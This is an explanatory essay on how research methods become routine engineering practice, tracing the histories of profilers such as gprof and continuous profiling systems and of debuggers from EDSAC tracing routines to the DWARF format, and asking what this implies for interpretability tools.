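# How research tools become routine engineering practice, and what stands in the way for interpretability

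## What it means for a research method to become routine

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model's internal computation produces its behaviour. A few AI companies use its methods on their own models, but most people who build models do not. Other methods that began as research are now routine. Programmers use profilers, such as gprof, to see where a program spends its time, and debuggers to pause a running program and find the cause of a fault. People who train neural networks rely on automatic differentiation to compute the gradients that training needs, and they rarely think about it. Whether interpretability can also become routine depends in part on what counts as routine.

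### Neural networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.3 and receives the inputs 2 and 1, the total is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the neuron passes on 0.7. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the total is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the neuron passes on 0. The numbers a neuron passes on are called its activations, and they vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed as long as the model is in use.

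Training sets a network's weights, which start as more or less random numbers. The computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times. Engineers don't choose any of a large language model's billions of weights by hand.

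If a payroll program overpays someone, a programmer can open the source code and find the line that a colleague wrote about overtime. With a neural network, anyone who has the model can print every weight and activation but still won't know what the numbers are for. Interpretability researchers try to explain them. Some train probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property in the activations, such as whether a sentence is about money. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, where they try to identify the internal parts of a network and the computation each part performs.

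### Four conditions

A method is routine practice when it meets four conditions:

1. People other than its inventors use it.
2. It runs by default, so that somebody has to make a choice in order to skip it.
3. A named decision depends on its result.
4. Its users know what it costs and how often it is wrong, and they accept both.

This working definition is meant to make a profiler and a probe comparable, and a reader could reasonably define "routine" differently.

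People must be able to use a routine method without its inventor's help, because the inventor knows things that the tool does not contain, such as which settings work, which results look odd, and when to discard a run and start again. Once other people can get sound results on their own, that knowledge has moved into the tool, the manual or an ordinary course. The method must also be the default, because an optional step is easy to drop when a deadline is near.

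A named decision is a specific one, such as whether a change goes into the product, which function an engineer rewrites, or whether a company releases a model. A result that only informs people's thinking does not qualify. One fair test of whether a decision depended on a result is whether people would have acted differently if the result had come out the other way.

Users need to know how much effort a method takes and how often it errs, but neither figure has to be low. Suppose a check examines 1,000 changes to a program, 10 of which contain a certain fault. It flags 8 of the 10, along with 50 sound changes, so only about one flag in seven is real. A team that knows these figures can decide whether finding 8 faults is worth 58 inspections. Without them, the team is guessing, and one bad week of false alarms may be enough to make it switch the check off.

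Whether a method is routine also depends on whose practice is measured. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, proposes measuring a technology's spread among the people it suits, not among all software developers. Her example is the reuse of existing code, which may be worthwhile only in organizations that build repeated versions of similar things. For interpretability, the suitable audience is presumably the people who train, check or deploy models, so web developers who never look inside a model are not evidence of slow adoption. Pfleeger concedes that a technology's audience is often hard to identify, and identifying it must be even harder for a young method.

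### Four hard cases

A research method can be useful without being routine, and many have helped once, when experts used them. For example, the researchers who invented a method might use it to inspect a model before release and find something so alarming that the company postpones the release. Few results have a larger effect on a decision. The method still would not be routine, because only its inventors would have used it, the audit would have happened only because someone thought to arrange it, and a single run cannot establish an error rate.

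A dashboard that nobody reads has not become routine, because its charts don't inform any decision. It runs every night on machines its inventors have never seen, at a cost the company knows to the dollar, but the company would lose nothing by switching it off. A log that people ignore for months and then search after a breakdown is a borderline case. It seems right to count it, because it helps them decide what to repair, even if only rarely.

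Dashboards like these are a reason to distrust figures on purchases, installations and course attendance. Pfleeger describes organizations that trained their developers in methodologies they then did not really use, or used wrongly. Some of the methodologies had failed to solve the problem they were meant for, and others did not fit how the organization worked. She also mentions CASE tools, programs meant to help people design and write software, which organizations bought for their developers and which later vanished from the market. A survey of who owned the tools would have counted all those buyers as adopters.

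A report required by law is harder to classify. Many people other than the inventors produce it, and the legal requirement makes producing it a very firm default. But its findings affect decisions only if a bad one can, for example, stop a sale or trigger an inspection. If the regulator checks only that the report exists, all that matters is whether it was filed.

The condition on error rates can fail here too, because a practice may be required before there is evidence for it. Pfleeger gives two examples. The US Department of Defense imposed Ada as its standard programming language when the benefits seemed too obvious to need careful evaluation. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods (roughly, mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a program does) for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how large the benefits were and software engineers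 did not even agree on what counted as a formal method. Zelkowitz, who studied how new software techniques reached the US space agency NASA, treats such imposition as a separate route to adoption, the "rule model". Pfleeger associates it with the last and most reluctant adopters, who change only once they are certain or when someone orders them to. A required report is therefore compulsory practice, and it becomes routine in the full sense if its findings can change what happens and someone has measured how often they are wrong.

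The last case is an automatic check that can block a release. It runs whenever an engineer submits a new version, and a failure stops that version from going out. The result and the decision are almost the same thing, so this is the clearest pass of the four. Most such checks have an override, though, and if engineers have learned to use it every time, the check only reports results, as a dashboard does. People can also obey a check for years without knowing how many of its blocks were mistakes, because nobody has counted.

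### How long earlier technologies took

Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, made one of the earliest attempts to measure how long software technologies take to go from idea to common use. According to Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, a master's thesis that examines the paper in detail, people in the American defence world worried at the time that new software techniques were not reaching the market fast enough for the large systems the military wanted. Redwine and Riddle therefore focused mainly on what could speed up the process.

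Locklear counts 17 technologies and 14 case studies, which specialists in each field carried out. The technologies fell into four groups. The first was major areas, such as compiler construction (how to build the programs that translate code into machine instructions), formal verification and knowledge-based systems. The second was single concepts, namely structured programming and abstract data types, two ways of keeping a program's parts orderly. The third, methodology, included a Navy programme for cutting software costs, a Defense Department development standard and an Air Force regulation. The fourth, "consolidated" technology, covered things assembled from many parts, such as the Unix operating system and the Smalltalk-80 programming system.

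To compare such different cases, the two researchers placed each on a six-phase scale. Shaw and Clements (2006), in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, later applied the same scale to their own field, the study of how to organize a program's large-scale structure. Their dates make the phases more concrete.

| Phase | What people do | What marks the end of the phase | Dates for software architecture |
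|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Investigate ideas and frame the questions | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem | 1985–1993 |
| Concept formulation | Pass ideas around, form a research community, solve parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration with a clear solution | 1992–1996 |
| Development and extension | Try out first applications and generalize the approach | A version that works well enough to use | 1995–2000 |
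| Internal enhancement and exploration | Use it on real problems, stabilize it, write training material | Use outside the group that developed it | 1996–2003 |
| External enhancement and exploration | Do the same in a wider community | Substantial evidence of value | 1998 onwards |
| Popularization | Sell and support finished versions | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community | 2000 onwards |

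The dates overlap a good deal. Shaw and Clements say the real chronology was less linear than the model, because different parts of the field moved at different speeds and publications lagged behind the work. They still conclude that software architecture went through all the model's phases roughly on schedule. They were judging their own field, and most of the signs of popularization they list, such as products, standards, university courses and the job title "software architect", show only that the field spread. They only occasionally mention a case where a result changed what engineers did. In one, a formal analysis of a standard for distributed simulations found inconsistencies before anyone had built the system, which avoided a large redesign.

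The six phases have the same gap. They include use by people other than the inventors, and evidence of value, which is close to a known error rate. But no phase requires that a method run by default or that its results affect a decision. Shaw and Clements write that a truly successful technology ends up "taken for granted, employed without fanfare", which describes a default well but would also fit the dashboard that nobody reads.

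The 1985 paper put the time from idea to readiness for wide use at 15 to 20 years, with a mean of 17 and a range of 11 to 23. Once a developed technology existed, reaching that readiness took another 7.5 years on average. If both averages cover the same cases, more than half of the 17 years passed before there was a developed technology to hand over. By Locklear's account, the internal phase, in which a group uses its own invention on real problems, took at least three years.

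These numbers cover the time until readiness, when somebody could begin to popularize the technology. The 40% and 70% milestones come later. Accounts also differ on the starting point. Pfleeger measures the longest case from concept formulation, while Locklear measures it from basic research. For software architecture, these two starting points are seven years apart.

Pfleeger's main criticism is that the study was "somewhat imprecise" about what a technology is, mixing processes, standards and products. Structured programming spreads when people change how they write code, and an operating system spreads when they install it. An Air Force regulation spreads because the Air Force requires it, so it is odd to average it with the other two. Pfleeger wanted future studies to define classes of technology that are comparable in size and effect. Her own definition (any method, technique, tool,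 procedure or paradigm used to develop or maintain software) is hardly narrower, though she defines each of those terms. She still found the result interesting because every kind of technology in the sample took longer than people would like to become common practice.

Locklear reports that the kinds also matured in different ways. Major areas took a long time, partly because separate pieces had to mature before the whole could advance. Concepts matured quickly but spread slowly beyond specialists, since most practitioners need a definite technique, preferably with a tool, before they can use an idea. Interpretability as a whole looks like a major area. A probe is one technique within it, and could become routine decades before the field does, or after the rest of the field has faded.

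Adding 17 years to a starting year for interpretability would not give a reliable date. According to Locklear, the 1985 study cautioned that it had too few cases to establish a normal course, and that it would be difficult if not impossible to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. The pace of the 1960s and 1970s may also no longer apply. Pfleeger observed in 1999 that companies were already adopting promising technologies well before there was clear evidence that they worked, which shortens the time to wide use because companies don't wait for that evidence.

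### The methods that never spread

Almost every study of how methods become routine is also limited by its sample, because researchers tend to look at methods that became routine and leave out those that didn't.

A made-up example shows how counting only successful methods affects the average time until a method is ready for wide use. Three methods start in 1965. One is ready in 1976, after 11 years, another is ready in 1988, after 23 years, and nobody ever adopts the third. Someone who averages the successful methods in 1990 will report 17 years, which leaves out the third method. Someone who did the same in 1985 would have reported 11 years, because the second method was not ready yet.

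By Locklear's account, six of the fourteen technologies in the 1985 sample had reached popularization: software engineering, compiler construction, structured programming, the Air Force regulation, Smalltalk-80 and Unix. Five more were in external use, knowledge-based systems had reached the internal phase, and software metrics and the Defense Department standard were still in development. The mean of 17 years can hardly rest on more than the first six, because the time to popularization can't be measured for a technology that hasn't reached it. The slow ones would have raised the mean had anyone waited for them. The sample also seems to contain no permanently abandoned methods. Specialists carried out a case study of each technology, and few would do that for an idea abandoned after two papers.

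For anyone who wants to know why methods spread, the lack of data on failures is a bigger problem than the skewed average. The traits that successful methods share are only possible causes of their success. Suppose every profiler that caught on came free with an operating system. If a hundred forgotten tools also came free with one, free distribution would not explain why the profilers caught on, and researchers who studied only the successful tools would have no way to find this out.

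Failed cases are therefore valuable evidence when a study includes them. The 1985 paper calls six factors critical because some of the technologies it studied failed without them. As Locklear describes them, the technology must be thoroughly worked out, meet a clearly recognized need, adapt to the habits of different groups of users, and come with reports of earlier good experience. Managers must be committed to it, and users must get training with plenty of examples. Other factors affect only the speed of adoption. High cost slows it, as does a new method that threatens practitioners who have worked well another way for years. Adoption is faster when the technology is simple or a small step from something people already use, and it can be almost immediate when there is already an urgent need. The list of critical factors is better grounded than one drawn from successes alone, but it comes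 from a handful of cases, and it would help to know how often a technology had all six and still failed.

Other studies select for influential work by design. In *The Impact Project*, Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues set out to identify the kinds of research contribution that had a substantial effect on software practice. That question is worthwhile, but it leaves out contributions that had no effect. In the NASA work that Pfleeger summarizes, Zelkowitz gave people a list of 200 technologies and asked each of them to name the five that had affected their work most. The top of the ranking, based on 44 replies, has eleven entries, led by workstations and personal computers. It doesn't show what happened to the rest of the 200. People who study how innovations spread call a related habit of mind pro-innovation bias. *Critiques*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, explains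 it as the assumption that every member of a target group will adopt an innovation and that nobody will reinvent or reject it.

One remedy is to start from published research, rather than the tools people remember, and check how far each piece got, so that the failures are counted too. Locklear describes a 2012 review in which Breivold, Crnkovic and Larsson sorted 82 studies of how software architectures change over time into the six phases. The three early phases, which end when a usable version exists, held 74 of the studies, including 42 in concept formulation. Only 8 had got any further. The review counted papers at one date, not methods, and some of the 74 may have led to something since.

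## How profiling became standard

Most programs consist of hundreds or thousands of functions, named blocks of code that each do one job. A profiler shows how much of the running time each function takes. Speeding up a function helps much only if the program spends a lot of time in it. If a function takes 2% of the running time, making it twice as fast saves 1%. One early profiler, gprof, stayed in daily use for decades, although its developers had written from the start that some of its figures could mislead.

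### How prof worked

Graham, Kessler and McKusick recall in *Retrospective* (2003) that the Unix operating system came with a profiler called prof, which had three parts. One part sat in the kernel, the core of the operating system. At every tick of the system clock, the kernel read the program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, and added one to a tally for that address. The tallies formed a histogram of where the program had spent its time. At 60 ticks a second, a program that ran for 10 seconds would produce 600 samples, and if 150 of them fell inside a sorting function, sorting had taken about 2.5 seconds.

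When a programmer asked for profiling, the compiler also inserted a call to a small counting routine at the start of every function. After the run, a separate program combined the histogram with the counts and printed a table of each function's number of calls, total time and average time per call. The counts were exact, but the times were estimates because the clock only sampled the program.

In the early 1980s Graham, Kessler and McKusick were in a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that was building tools for writing compilers and rewriting parts of Unix. These were the largest programs many in the group had ever worked on, and prof's tables were becoming less useful to them. They had split their code into small, general functions, so the time for one operation was spread over several rows of the table. Many parts of the program also shared the same functions. If prof reported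 five million calls to a function that compares two strings, a programmer couldn't tell which parts of the program were making them. Graham and colleagues write that they wanted to understand the abstractions in their system (the larger jobs, such as looking up a name), and that these did not match the functions. Splitting code into small, general functions was good programming practice, so the problem was going to get worse.

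### What gprof added

The group's rules were to change only what they had to and to keep the tool efficient. They left the histogram almost unchanged and replaced the counting routine. *gprof* (Graham, Kessler and McKusick, 1982) describes the new method.

The first change was to record each function's callers. When function A calls function B, the computer stores a return address, the place in A where execution resumes after B finishes. The new counting routine runs at the start of B, uses that address to identify the caller, and adds one to a count for the pair "A calls B". The routine keeps the counts in memory and saves them when the program exits, because writing out a record of every call would have taken longer than running most programs.

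gprof then builds a call graph, a diagram with a point for each function and an arrow from each caller to each function it calls. It starts with the functions that call nothing else and passes their time up the arrows. If S(r) is the time a function r spends in its own code, its total time T(r) is

A function's total time is the time spent in its own code plus a share of the total time of each function it calls. That share is the number of calls it makes to the other function divided by all calls to that function.

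In the 1982 paper's sample entry, a function named EXAMPLE spends 0.5 seconds in its own code and inherits 3.0 seconds from the functions it calls, for a total of 3.5 seconds. CALLER1 makes four of the ten outside calls to EXAMPLE and CALLER2 makes the other six, so gprof attributes 1.4 of those seconds to CALLER1 and 2.1 to CALLER2.

This procedure fails when functions call each other in a cycle. If A calls B and B calls A, neither is at the bottom, and the procedure would pass time between them forever. gprof finds every group of functions that can all reach one another through calls and treats the group as one function. It divides the group's total time among the outside callers in proportion to how often they call into the group, and passes no time along calls between members. gprof also searches the program's machine code for calls that could have happened but didn't in this run, and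 adds them to the graph with a count of zero. It passes no time along these calls either, but including them keeps the groups the same from one run to the next.

The report has two parts. The flat profile lists functions by the time they spend in their own code, much as prof did. In the authors' experience, it usually showed that no single function dominated. The call graph profile ranks functions by total time, including time spent in the functions they call, and prints each function's callers and callees around it. The authors also used it to find their way around code someone else wrote. To change a program's output format, for example, they could look up the system call that writes output and see which functions called it.

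### gprof's known error

gprof's rule for sharing out time rests on the assumption that every call to a function takes the average time. Suppose a search function uses 2 seconds over ten calls, nine from A and one from B. gprof charges A 1.8 seconds and B 0.2. But A may always search a list of ten names while B searches a list of a million, so that B's single call took 1.9 seconds and A's nine calls took 0.1 between them. The charge to A is then 18 times too high. An engineer who trusted it could spend an afternoon reducing A's searches in order to save, at most, a tenth of a second.

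A longer run does not reduce this error. *GNU gprof* (Fenlason and Stallman, 2026), the manual for the current version, explains that ordinary sampling error shrinks in relative terms as a program runs longer. The expected error in n samples is the square root of n, so at 100 samples a second, a function that runs for 1 second has an error of about 10%, and one that runs for 100 seconds has an error of about 1%. But if the search example ran ten times as long, gprof would attribute 18 of the 20 seconds to A, which would be just as wrong. The size of this error depends on how uneven the calls are, which gprof does not record.

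Spivey (2003), in *Fast, accurate call graph profiling*, describes a function in GCC, a widely used compiler, that had two callers. One made 13 of the 76 calls, or 17%, but accounted for only 0.20 of the function's 7.62 seconds, or 2.6%. gprof's rule would have assigned that caller about 1.3 seconds, more than six times the actual figure. Spivey was presenting a rival profiler and had reason to look for such cases, but he reports several similar imbalances in the same compiler, each in a routine that took around 5% of the running time.

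Functions that call each other in a cycle were also hard to profile. When Graham and colleagues profiled the Unix kernel, a few rarely used calls linked its major subsystems into large cycles, so they could not get useful timings for parts such as the networking code. They added an option to leave chosen calls out of the analysis, which worked if the user knew the program well or was willing to experiment. The 1982 paper offers no easy remedy for some compilers, in which most of the important functions call each other.

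The 1982 paper itself states the assumption about average times and warns that it can hide differences between callers. Ponder and Fateman criticized the assumption in a 1988 journal article, which Levison summarized for a Unix mailing list in *profiling problems* (1990). In today's manual, Fenlason and Stallman work through an example of the error much like the one above and hope that someone will one day remove the assumption. Meanwhile, they judge that for a novice the estimates are "usually more useful than misleading".

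### Why gprof lasted

Twenty years later, Graham and colleagues asked why their profiler was still in daily use despite its well-known flaws. They did not answer directly, but the history they told suggests some reasons.

One reason gprof became standard is that it took very little work to use. Programmers recompiled with one extra option (`-pg` in the GNU version), ran the program as usual and read the report. They did not have to plan for profiling when they wrote the code, and anyone who had used prof already knew the routine. This fits Redwine and Riddle's finding that a technology spreads faster when it is a small step from something people already use.

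Low overhead is another likely reason, though the figures conflict. The 1982 paper reported 5 to 30% extra running time. Two decades later, Spivey measured 99% for GCC, 134% for the typesetting program TeX and 195% for a small interpreter, so the programs took two to three times as long. Every call runs gprof's counting routine, so the overhead grows with the number of calls, and TeX made 32.6 million of them in a job that normally took 5.3 seconds. That could explain much of the discrepancy, as could differences between machines. The slowdown barely distorted the result for TeX. gprof attributed 5.32 seconds to the program, against 5.30 without profiling. People also used gprof on test runs when they had a performance problem, so they could tolerate a run that took three times as long.

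Distribution clearly helped gprof spread. It shipped with the Berkeley Software Distribution, the university's version of Unix, and people ported it to all the other major versions. The GNU project, which writes free software for Unix-like systems, then adopted and extended it, and Graham and colleagues think this assured its spread. But prof had also come with Unix, so distribution cannot be the whole explanation. Programmers who had both presumably preferred gprof for its information about callers. This account comes from gprof's inventors, who give no count of users and no comparison with profilers that nobody adopted.

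The error may also have done less harm than its size suggests. The flat profile and the call counts don't depend on the assumption about average times. Speeding up the search function helps both A and B, even if gprof has attributed too much of its time to one of them. A false lead wastes some work, but the engineer can discover it by timing the program again. The 1982 paper recommends profiling, removing one bottleneck, and profiling again. gprof's developers did this to gprof itself until reading the data files took most of its running time.

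So an inaccurate tool can become routine, at least where its users can easily find out when it has misled them. Gprof failed only one condition of the definition used here, since it did not run unless somebody chose to recompile a program for it. Later profilers met that condition, but to do so they needed a way to collect data with less overhead.

### Call-stack sampling

While a program runs, the computer keeps a list, known as the call stack, of the functions that have started but not yet finished. If the main program has called B and B has called the search function, the stack is main, B, search. A profiler can record the whole stack at each clock tick instead of only the current instruction.

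In the search example, 2 seconds at 100 samples a second give about 200 stacks that end in the search function. About 190 would include B and about 10 would include A, so the profiler would attribute about 1.9 seconds to B. This requires no assumption about average calls. Rings of calls are no longer a problem either, because the profiler can count each function once per sample, however often it appears in the stack. Graham and colleagues say that modern profilers solve both of gprof's problems this way. Reading a whole stack takes longer than reading one address, but the profiler can make up for it by sampling less often. It can also use work done for debuggers, including the fixed layout that lets it trace the stack upwards and the symbol tables that turn addresses into function names.

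Spivey points out that stack sampling does not give complete call counts, which are useful in their own right for finding faults, such as a function that runs a thousand times more often than it should. His own profiler kept the counts by updating a compact record of the active functions at every call and return. It was accurate, but it made the three test programs take about twice as long, roughly the same slowdown as gprof.

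### Always-on profiling

The overhead of a profiler that only takes samples grows as it samples more often. Its designers choose the sampling rate, so they can keep the overhead low enough that nobody needs to switch the profiler off. They can't limit overhead this way in a profiler that records something at every call, because the program determines how many calls it makes.

Anderson, Berc and colleagues (1997), in *Continuous Profiling*, described an early system of this kind at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Like prof, it sampled only the program counter, but it took more than 5,200 samples a second on each processor and covered the whole machine, including the kernel. Most workloads slowed down by 1 to 3%. Counters built into the processor interrupted the work after a certain number of events. The system varied this interval at random, since samples at regular intervals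 can fall into step with other regular activity and skew the results. It could profile existing programs without recompiling them. Anderson and colleagues put gprof in their "high" overhead class (a slowdown of 20% or more) and judged such tools too slow for continuous use in production. They report that their system pinpointed a fault in a commercial database, and that fixing it cut the time for one query from 180 hours to 14.

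Google extended the idea from single machines to whole data centres with a system that Ren and colleagues described in *Google-Wide Profiling* (2010). At any moment, the system profiles a small subset of the company's machines and records a sample of events on each. It uses these samples to build daily profiles of several thousand applications. A blog post, *Continuous profiling at Google* (2011), quotes the paper as explaining that the teams that own the applications would not accept a delay of more than a few percent. The profiling team therefore measured its own overhead to keep it below that limit. By 2010, the system had covered nearly all of Google's machines for several years.

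Profiling all of a company's programs can reveal processor use that no single team would notice. A compression library that takes a few percent of each program's time matters little to that program's owners. According to the same post, Google found that one such library, zlib, was using nearly 5% of all its processor cycles, and this prompted the company to act. The profiling system had therefore led to a specific decision, and it also met the other conditions for routine practice. It ran by default, on programs whose owners had not built the profiler, and its overhead and sampling error were known.

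Teams can still turn off a default profiler if its overhead is too high. Kennelly (2022), in *Performance Tip of the Week #60*, describes profilers that run inside Google's programs and record things such as where the programs allocate memory. Some services switched off one profiler with high overhead until its developers moved it to sampling. Another Google profiler was halfway between optional and default. According to Google's documentation, the company's developers routinely built it into their programs, where it stayed inactive until somebody set a variable. The documentation advises some caution about doing this in production, since any user could then turn the profiler on.

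Outside companies can now buy the always-on version as a service. Google Cloud's *Cloud Profiler overview* puts the overhead at under 5% while the profiler is collecting data, and commonly under 0.5% when averaged over time and across all copies of a program. These are the vendor's own figures, but the gap between them shows how much profiling only part of the time reduces the overhead.

### Profilers for model training

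Engineers train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that repeatedly have to wait for one another's results, so a fault on one machine can delay all the rest. To find the cause of a delay, engineers need to know what the CPUs, the GPUs and the network between them were doing at the same moment. A profiler that covers only one of these can miss the cause.

PyTorch, a widely used software library for building and training neural networks, includes a profiler that records such events. PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023) describes how engineers at Meta made it possible to collect these records from training jobs without changing the users' code. They added hooks to PyTorch's optimizer, the component that updates the weights at each training step, and a background program triggers the recording. A second Meta tool, described on PyTorch's site, also profiles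 unmodified models, for a length of time that the user chooses. Meta automated profiling because a tool that required a specialist would have reached very few of its jobs. According to @Scale (2023), the company ran tens of thousands of AI jobs a day and had thousands of machine-learning engineers, but orders of magnitude fewer specialists in AI performance.

Other companies have since adopted continuous profiling. *EROICA* (2025), from Alibaba Cloud and the University of Illinois, describes a service that had run for a year and a half on clusters with about 100,000 GPUs in total and diagnosed difficult performance problems with a 97.5% success rate. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes another Alibaba system, which combines call-stack sampling on CPUs with records of GPU work and communication between GPUs. The paper reports an overhead below 0.4%, compared with 10 to 30%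 for existing tools. Over more than a year on more than 80,000 GPUs, the system helped engineers diagnose 94 confirmed problems, and the median diagnosis time fell from days to about 10 minutes.

*ARGUS* (2026) compares the ARGUS profiler with existing ones. Its developers trained the same model for 1,000 steps on 8 and then on 32 GPUs, with each profiler switched on throughout. ARGUS added less than 2% to the running time, and the developers found PyTorch's profiler unsuitable for continuous use. With Nsight Systems, a profiler from the GPU maker NVIDIA, training began to produce invalid numbers at the tenth step on 8 GPUs and hung on 32. The developers were testing their own product, on far fewer GPUs than the clusters of over 10,000 it is meant for, and a tool that fails when left on may still work well for a short recording. Still, a profiler that can ruin a training run is unlikely to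 become a default, even if it collects good data.

In all of these reports, the people who built the system also measured its success. A count of confirmed problems gives little information about how often engineers pursued the wrong cause because of a profiler. But engineers can test a diagnosis by replacing the suspect machine or changing a setting, then checking whether the next training steps get faster.

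### Why errors in a profile can be settled

Profilers measure time, and nobody disputes what that means. When gprof attributes 0.2 seconds to B for a call that took 1.9 seconds, the figure is wrong, and anyone with a more accurate profiler can prove it. Users could therefore learn which of gprof's numbers to trust, and researchers could show that a new profiler was better. If gprof had instead scored how "important" each function was, Spivey could not have shown so easily that a score was six times too high.

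Even measuring time requires some choices. gprof samples a program only while it is running. Fenlason and Stallman warn that a function which creates more data than fits in memory may be very slow, because the computer keeps moving data to and from the disk, and yet appear in the report to use little time. An engineer who cares about how long users wait needs a different measure. Calls that form a cycle also require a choice. Suppose A calls B, B's work leads back to A, and this second run of A calls C. Spivey had to decide whether the time spent in C belonged to A's call to B or to its call to C, and chose the latter. Someone else could choose differently, but two people who apply the same written convention to the same run should get the same answer.

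Profilers also report their results in units that programmers created. Each function has a name, a boundary and a purpose that somebody wrote it for. The Berkeley group complained that the functions in prof's reports did not match the larger jobs they had in mind, but they could describe those jobs and use gprof to follow the calls that made them up. The analogy with interpretability tools is weakest here, because nobody chose or named the parts of a trained neural network.

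## How debugging became standard

Debugging is finding and correcting mistakes in a program. In 1951 Stanley Gill, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a paper on diagnosing mistakes in programs for the EDSAC, the computer at the university's Mathematical Laboratory. Gill had begun research there in autumn 1949, and the catalogue of his papers from the Centre for Scientific Archives shows that the work also became a chapter of his doctoral thesis.

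The need for debugging surprised early programmers. They had assumed that they would think hard, write the program and be done, as Cox (2008) recounts in *The Discovery of Debugging*. The EDSAC's log for 7 May 1949 records a failed attempt to print a table of primes, and a correct program did not run until two days later. Maurice Wilkes, who had led the building of the machine, then tried a harder problem, the Airy differential equation. According to Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999), his program had 20 mistakes in 126 lines, some of them typing errors such as a V for a U. In *The Airy tape*, Campbell-Kelly (1992) uses a surviving paper tape of the program to explain why Cambridge began to develop debugging aids.

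### Printing a record of the run

An EDSAC program was a list of simple instructions, or orders, each written as a letter and an address in memory. Most early computers had a button that executed one order at a time, and many had displays that showed the contents of memory. A programmer could look for a mistake by pressing the button and watching the displays. In their textbook *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer* (second edition, 1957), Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill judged this very slow, especially when the displays were in binary. They preferred to let the machine run without interruption and print a record, which the programmer could study at leisure.

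The simplest record was a "post-mortem". Once the program had stopped, the operator loaded a small routine that printed part of the memory. This showed only the final state, so the laboratory also had checking routines that followed the program as it ran. One kind printed the letter of each order as the machine executed it, and started a new line whenever the program jumped.

*Programming the EDSAC* (Herbert, 2022) reproduces the output of one of these routines, C7, for a program that calculates reciprocals. The first line of the trace is STATATAG, where S means subtract, T store the result, A add, and G jump if the result is negative. The program's own answers appear further down, 4999999999 for one half and 3333333333 for one third, with more letters between them. A programmer who knew which orders to expect could find the exact point where the machine did something else. Another routine,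 C10, traced the arithmetic and printed numbers instead of letters.

Tracing made programs run much more slowly, and if the mistake came late in a run, most of the printing was wasted. Wilkes and colleagues conceded that tracing had proved less widely applicable than once seemed likely. They expected the simplest methods to become the most popular, and thought it mattered even how easily someone working under pressure at the machine could find the right tape. The history of gprof also suggests that simplicity and ease of use help a tool become popular.

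The team behind LEO, an office computer that the catering company Lyons was developing, also wrote a memo on checking routines in August 1949, according to the Centre for Computing History's *File of Check Routines*. IBM later included routines for printing memory and tracing programs in a manual for its 1620 computer (IBM, 1961), so customers did not have to invent their own.

### Breakpoints and symbol tables

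The EDSAC's programmers wrote in almost the same orders that the trace printed. That changed with higher-level languages, in which a compiler turns each line into several machine instructions. Wilkerson's *The JOVIAL Checker*, which describes an early debugging aid for the JOVIAL language, reported that such languages had greatly reduced the number of errors in programs but had saved virtually no debugging time. Programmers still had to read machine language when something went wrong.

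A source-level debugger lets programmers debug a program in the language they wrote it in. It relies on a symbol table, which the compiler produces along with the program. The table records the address where the instructions for each line begin, the name and address of each function, and the type and location of each variable.

Suppose line 42 of a payroll program calculates overtime, and its instructions start at address 4200. An engineer who wants the program to pause there sets a breakpoint on line 42. On a typical system, this happens:

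1. The debugger finds address 4200 in the symbol table, saves the instruction stored there and writes a special "trap" instruction over it.
2. When the processor reaches the trap, the operating system pauses the program and notifies the debugger.
3. The debugger reads the current address, looks it up in the table and displays line 42.
4. When the engineer chooses to continue, the debugger restores the original instruction, runs it, puts the trap back and lets the program go on.

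The EDSAC library's check-point routine was a forerunner of this. It wrote jump orders into chosen places in a program, and each jump led to code that printed some information and then returned.

While the payroll program is paused, the engineer can ask for the value of `hours`. The symbol table might record that `hours` is a 4-byte integer stored 8 bytes into the current function's part of the call stack (the list of unfinished functions). The debugger reads those 4 bytes and prints 45. If the employee worked only 35 hours, the mistake happened before line 42, and the call stack shows which function passed in the wrong number.

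Compilers make debugging harder when they optimize a program. *Introduction to the DWARF Debugging Format* (Eager, 2012) explains that compilers move, combine and remove instructions, and may not preserve the link between an instruction and its source line. The debugger has to reverse much of this work to show the program in terms of its source code. According to Eager, debugging optimized programs was considered an advanced feature in the fairly recent past.

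### Why debuggers needed shared conventions

A debugger can use a symbol table only if it can read the compiler's format. If five compilers and four debuggers each had their own format, developers might have to make 20 pairings work. With one common format, each of the nine programs needs to support only that format.

Compilers and debuggers also have to interpret the entries the same way. Eager describes older formats that didn't record the size of an ordinary integer. The compiler and debugger were supposed to use the same size, but it was often undocumented. Suppose a compiler stores the numbers 5 and 1 next to each other in 16 bits each, and the debugger reads 32 bits. On many machines it will print 65,541 instead of 5, and the engineer may look for a bug that does not exist.

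A debugger also depends on the operating system. According to Eager's slides for a Linux meeting, *DWARF Debugging Format* (2012), the program file supplies names and addresses, the processor supplies the contents of memory and registers, and the operating system supplies the location of shared libraries and a way to control another program.

DWARF, now a common format for symbol tables, took a long time to become a stable standard. Brian Russell developed it at Bell Labs in 1988 for one compiler and one debugger. The Programming Languages SIG, a working group of the industry body Unix International, documented the format in 1992 and stated that it favoured no particular compiler or debugger. The group released a draft of version 2 in 1993, but then lost its sponsor when Unix International disbanded. Unix International had relied on support from a consortium of companies that built computers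 around a Motorola processor, and the consortium collapsed after Motorola dropped the processor, which had serious flaws. Several organizations then extended DWARF separately and documented their changes badly. Eager, who chaired the committee that later revived the work, thought the format was splitting into incompatible versions. The committee published version 3 in December 2005, 17 years after Russell's original.

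Official approval was not enough to make a debugging format common. IEEE-695 became a formal standard in 1990, yet in 2012 Eager found it used only on a few small processors, while stabs, which had no formal standard, was still widespread. DWARF may have lasted partly because people who write compilers and debuggers maintain it together. The DWARF Committee's draft of version 6 (2025) lists contributors from Google and Apple, among others.

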